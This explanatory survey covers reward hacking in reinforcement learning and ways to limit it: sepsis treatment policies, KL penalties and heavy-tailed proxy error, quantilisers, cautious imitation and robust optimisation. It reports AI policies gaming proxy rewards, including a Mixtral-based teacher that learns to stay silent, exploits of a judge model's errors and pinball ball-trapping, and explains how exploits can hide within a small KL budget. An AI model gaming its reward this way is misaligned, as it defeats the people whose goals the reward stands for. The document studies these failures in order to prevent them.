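Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports a later study that casts doubt on much of the research on reinforcement learning for sepsis. Shengpu Tang and colleagues found a timing error in 80% of the papers they examined, including their own earlier work.

The error arises when researchers divide records into blocks of time and pair a summary of the patient's vital signs in each block with the treatment given in that block. The summary includes readings taken after the treatment has begun to work. If a vasopressor given in the first hour restores a patient's blood pressure, the record may pair normal blood pressure with the drug. The system then learns as though the doctor had seen normal blood pressure and chosen to give the drug.

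Test data prepared in the same way contains the same error, so the policy scores well on it. In simulations based on clinical data, policies with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. Pairing each summary with the next block's treatment fixes the timing. With this fix, policies lowered mortality by an estimated 8–10% in simulation, but no patient has yet benefited.

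### From a learned rule to a trial

The strongest claim for a learned sepsis policy concerns the simpler decision of when to add vasopressin, a second drug, for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to train a policy that decides every hour whether to start vasopressin. They then compared its advice with the treatment that 10,217 patients received at 227 other hospitals.

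The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. When a doctor's decision matched the policy's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

With only two options at each step, the policy has far less room to find strange actions than the AI Clinician had. But its benefit was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues discounted later rewards more heavily, used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the reward equal weight. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of a match and the chance of survival by about 46% could also explain the benefit.

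The reward may have favoured vasopressin. It combined survival with blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose and two other measures. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the policy could earn reward from these immediate effects whether or not more patients survived.

Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautioned that the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

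A randomised trial published in October 2026 tested earlier vasopressin, though not this policy. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that the trial compared two hospital-wide strategies in 3,959 patients. One recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended waiting until it reached 0.4.

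| | Learned policy | Doctors in the records | Trial, early strategy | Trial, late strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% | 31% | 68% | 43% |
| Median dose of other vasopressors at the start | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Deaths within 28 days | Not tested | Not comparable | 31.8% | 33.0% |

The trial's figures for vasopressin use cover the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ between the strategies. Starting earlier did not significantly reduce deaths. Even if the patients had been split evenly, chance alone would often produce a gap of 1.2 percentage points. For the same reason, a modest benefit remains possible.

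The policy's most obvious change to current practice was to give vasopressin to more patients and start it at lower doses of norepinephrine. A similar change brought no clear benefit in the trial. In the records, following the policy was also associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, but in the trial the median number of days without that therapy was 29 under both strategies. A policy that picks the right moment for each patient could still do better than a fixed threshold.

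## Which forms of regularisation prevent the failure, and what do they cost?

Methods that keep a policy close to familiar behaviour reduce the risk of serious harm but also limit how much the policy can improve on that behaviour. For example, a sepsis policy that stays close to what doctors already do is unlikely to do anything terrible, but it will offer little improvement. Early stopping limits how long the policy trains, occupancy-based penalties limit which situations it brings about, offline methods keep it to recorded actions, and reference resets allow the reference policy to change. The most common method is the KL penalty, and whether it is enough depends on how frequent extreme errors in the proxy are.

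### When a weaker penalty gives more true value

Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the average true value above any level if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. A quantity is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls.

Suppose the true value and the error are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and the proxy is their sum. With a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence, the optimal policy has an average true value of 1/β, an average proxy score of 2/β and a KL divergence of 1/β². The average proxy score is always twice the average true value, but weakening the penalty still increases the true value. For example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises its average from 1 to 2.

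### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no distance

When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that copies the reference almost all the time but raises the chance of a proxy score above some very high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average.

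The KL divergence is roughly p × ln(p/q), where p is the new chance of exceeding the threshold t and q is the old one. As t grows, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero.

The table uses c = 10 and gives the proxy score a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration. The last column assumes that the true value follows a standard normal distribution under the reference, so a policy K nats from the reference can raise it by at most √(2K).

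| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |

Replacing 10 with 1,000 would raise the gain in proxy reward to 1,500, and a high enough threshold would still bring the KL divergence close to zero. A stronger penalty doesn't help much. Even at β = 10, the penalty for the policy in the third row is only 0.2 points, compared with a gain of 15.

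The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by giving up quality elsewhere, and it loses much less proxy reward by giving up quality.

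A limit on the reward for each output rules out the construction. If no output can score more than 1, an exploit that appears once in 1,000 attempts adds at most 0.001 to the average. Rewards for correct mathematical answers have such a limit, which is another reason training on them can work without a penalty. But a limit can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. If a stock-trading system's losses stop counting at $1 million, losing $1 billion lowers its reward no more than losing $1 million.

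### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous, but Llama's text is closer to what a real reference policy produces.

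Random samples give little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate very highly. The best scored about 2.2, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. The search found none of the exploits that the theorem describes, which gain high reward with little divergence from Llama, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

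These results make it harder to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed error that is independent of the true value should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error does depend on the true value, so that whatever raises the error also makes the answer worse. If so, light tails alone do not rule out a decline, as the earlier example of a proxy that was noisier for bad candidates showed.

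### Capping how much likelier any action can become

A KL penalty fails in the construction because it lets the policy multiply the probability of a very rare output by a very large factor. In the third row of the table, scores above 10,000 become about 900 million times more likely. The formula Korbak and colleagues derive for the optimal penalised policy sets no limit on this factor, which grows exponentially with the reward. At β = 1, if one output scores 20 points more than another, its probability is multiplied by a factor about 485 million times larger.

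A quantiliser limits the factor directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser with a setting of q = 1% works as follows:

1. Rank the reference policy's possible actions by proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up 1% of the reference's probability.
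3. Choose among them at random, in the same proportions as the reference would.

No action can then become more than 1/q = 100 times as likely as under the reference. Now take any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. The expected cost is a sum of probabilities times costs, and no probability has grown by more than 100 times, so

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference.

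If people cause a market crash in one out of a million trading decisions, the quantiliser causes a crash in at most one out of 10,000. Choosing the best of 100 answers from a language model also makes any given answer at most 100 times more likely, because an answer can be chosen only if it appears among the 100.

The next table shows how often a policy could take one harmful action that the proxy favours under this cap and two other limits. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions.

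| Limit on the policy | If the reference takes the action once in a billion times | If the reference never takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 1% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 25% | 0% |
| Probability ratio of at most 100 | 0.00001% | 0% |

A 1% quantiliser is 4.6 nats from the reference, so the last two rows allow the same KL divergence. However, a KL limit lets the policy use almost all of that divergence on one rare action, while a cap forces it to spread the change over many actions.

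The cap still works when tails are heavy, for the same reason. If a cap of 100 were applied to the policy in the third row of the earlier table, scores above 10,000 would be so rare that they would add less than 0.00001 points to the average.

### What a quantiliser can and cannot guarantee

The bound protects only against actions that the reference policy takes with probability much lower than q. In the ramp example, the human-like reference policy stops 1% of the time and stopping scores highest on the proxy, so a 1% quantiliser would stop every time.

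Limiting the harm also doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 candidates had a glitch that inflated its score by at least 10. Sampling from the top 10% of scores gives an average true value of about 1.2, and sampling from the top 1% gives about 1.7. The top 0.1% consists almost entirely of candidates with glitches, so its average is about zero. The best cutoff depends on how common glitches are, which designers usually don't know.

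*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of total performance. If the reference's hidden cost averages at most k, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

| Share of actions sampled | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
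| 10% | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 100 | −83 |

The 10% setting has the best guarantee here because good actions are fairly common. If the top 10% scored only 10.5 on average, imitation would be safer. *When to use quantilization* also concludes that quantilisation is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are substantially better than imitation.

The quantiliser's guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value. Suppose half of the reference's actions carry a hidden benefit of a million points and the other half a hidden penalty of a million. These cancel out, so the reference looks harmless on average, but the quantiliser might keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that without limits on the hidden part of the reward, imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

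Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the program can score points by trapping the ball between bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilisers learned by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations.

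The quantilisers beat reinforcement learning trained on the proxy in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where the strictest one used the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations, or about 38. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, Video Pinball, was the only task where the guarantee applied, so the theory poorly predicted where the method would improve on imitation.

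### Why the bound weakens over many decisions

A quantiliser can choose one action at a time or a whole plan at once. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and the reference takes each one 1% of the time, so the disaster happens once in ten billion attempts. A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% at every step can make each step up to 10 times as likely. These increases multiply over the five steps, so the disaster could become 100,000 times as likely and happen once in 100,000 attempts.

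This problem does not arise if losses add up independently, as when one day's trading loss does not affect the next. Each day's expected loss is then at most ten times the reference's, and so is the expected total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to environments where each action affects later states, and gives an efficient algorithm for calculating the policy when the environment is small and known.

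Ranking whole plans restores the original bound but leaves much less room for improvement. A cap of 100 on a plan with 1,000 decisions allows an average KL divergence of only 0.0046 nats per decision, so the policy must make most decisions almost exactly as the reference would.

### When the reference is only a guess about people

KL penalties and quantilisers both rely on the reference policy rarely doing anything terrible. In practice, the reference policy is usually a neural network trained to imitate people, and it can give some probability to actions those people would never take. If the network takes such an action 0.1% of the time, a policy that copies the network exactly has zero KL divergence from the network but infinite KL divergence from the people.

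Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that better imitation would not solve this. They consider an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computer program that might describe how people act, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length.

For any program that fits the records, another program behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, then maximises the proxy reward. Earlier records cannot rule out the second program, because both have made the same predictions so far. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator has to give it about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that switches to maximising the proxy after the event then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it keeps running, even if the people the imitator models would never behave that way.

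More data barely helps, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly over time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite very large datasets.

The ideal imitator would need unlimited computing power, so the researchers tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student, played by Mixtral. The reward was how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the reference, and training capped the policy's KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

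With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of it.

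GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can routinely do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the policy's behaviour probably diverged more from people's than from Mixtral's.

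The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can use a small KL budget to switch an imitator to a simple, unhelpful pattern. It does not show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, and Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator. It also gives a practical reason to measure the total KL divergence of an interaction, because 10 nats over 256 tokens looks negligible when expressed as 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total budget, empty responses were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

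### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two models remain. One assigns probabilities of 60% to braking, 39% to steering and 1% to accelerating, and the other assigns 70%, 30% and 0%. The cautious imitator brakes with probability 60%, steers with probability 30% and never accelerates. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks the person what to do.

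If the imitator's set of plausible models includes an accurate model of the person, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the person, so it can't take an action the person would never take. The drawback is that someone has to answer the imitator's requests for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare in the long run, but the method requires too much computation to use as it stands, and nobody has tested it on a language model. An approximation with a few neural networks might miss the one plausible model that would have ruled out a disaster.

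### Correcting the proxy instead of restraining the policy

Designers can also make the reward more conservative without limiting how far the policy can change. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and might give each answer the lowest of the models' scores. If three models score an ordinary answer 5, 6 and 5, it gets 5. If they score a piece of gibberish 12, 3 and −1, it gets −1. This works when the models' scores for bad answers differ, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. The molecule generators described earlier produced implausible compounds even when separate predictors agreed. Training extra reward models also takes more computing power.

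Robust optimisation needs only one reward model but assumes that the model's scores may be wrong by a limited amount. The standard version chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward any policy could get if the errors were known.

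Suppose three possible answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores can add up to at most δ. The table shows how often each method would give each answer.

| δ | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 40%, 35%, 25% |

To maximise worst-case value, a policy should give the leading answers equally often, because the most damaging error lowers the score of its most common answer. When the aim is to minimise regret, the most damaging error raises the score of an answer the policy rarely gives. The policy therefore gives some probability to answers with similar scores, but still gives the higher-scoring answer more often.

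For language models, Wang and colleagues turn this into a bonus added to the proxy reward, with no KL penalty. The assumed error grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In their experiments, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO, and only 0.79 when optimising worst-case value. These figures compare whole training methods, so they do not isolate the gain over a KL penalty. They also do not show how far the reward fell after its peak.

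The method still depends on the proxy's ranking. If the top answer in the example were gibberish that the reward model overrated, the policy would give it 75% of the time at δ = 2. A larger δ would lower that percentage, but only by moving the policy towards a uniform choice among all possible texts, most of which are also gibberish.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead steers training towards places where the proxy is more likely to be accurate. The paper argues that reward hacking often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its score. For example, a language model acting as judge might accept a wrong answer because of its formatting. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, and true quality changes gradually, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them.

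The gradient measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which favours flat maxima over sharp ones. In one run on school mathematics problems, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge model's errors and its true accuracy collapsed. The collapse did not occur with gradient regularisation. The paper reports that this method outperformed a KL penalty with learned rewards, a model as judge, and rule-based mathematics rewards. In the rule-based case, it kept the policy from concentrating on the format of its answers.

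The theory assumes continuous actions, but text consists of separate words. It also does not show that training avoids regions that are flat but wrong. A preference for longer answers could be such a region, because each extra sentence raises the score a little and no small change in wording reveals the error.

### The price of excluding the unforeseen

An anchor restricts actions according to how rare they are under the reference, whether they are good or bad. Suppose people would come up with a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts and a disastrous one just as rarely, and the proxy rates both highly. A cap of 100 times the reference probability limits each plan to one in ten million. Designers would have to raise the cap to 100 million to let the policy choose the brilliant plan 10% of the time, and the policy could then choose the disastrous plan just as often.

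How much performance this sacrifices depends on how far the best behaviour is from the reference. The molecule generator lost almost nothing, because sulphur-free molecules that resembled real drugs were close to its starting point. A Go program held close to human play would have lost most of what self-play discovered. Cohen and colleagues accept that their cautious imitator would limit a system's potential, and expect performance only moderately above human level.

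Methods that correct the proxy can in principle separate the two plans, because they do not directly limit rare actions. But they need some sign that the proxy is wrong, such as disagreement between reward models or a sharp peak in the score. If an unforeseen harm produces no such sign, the only remaining safeguards are an anchor and a person's judgement of the particular plan.
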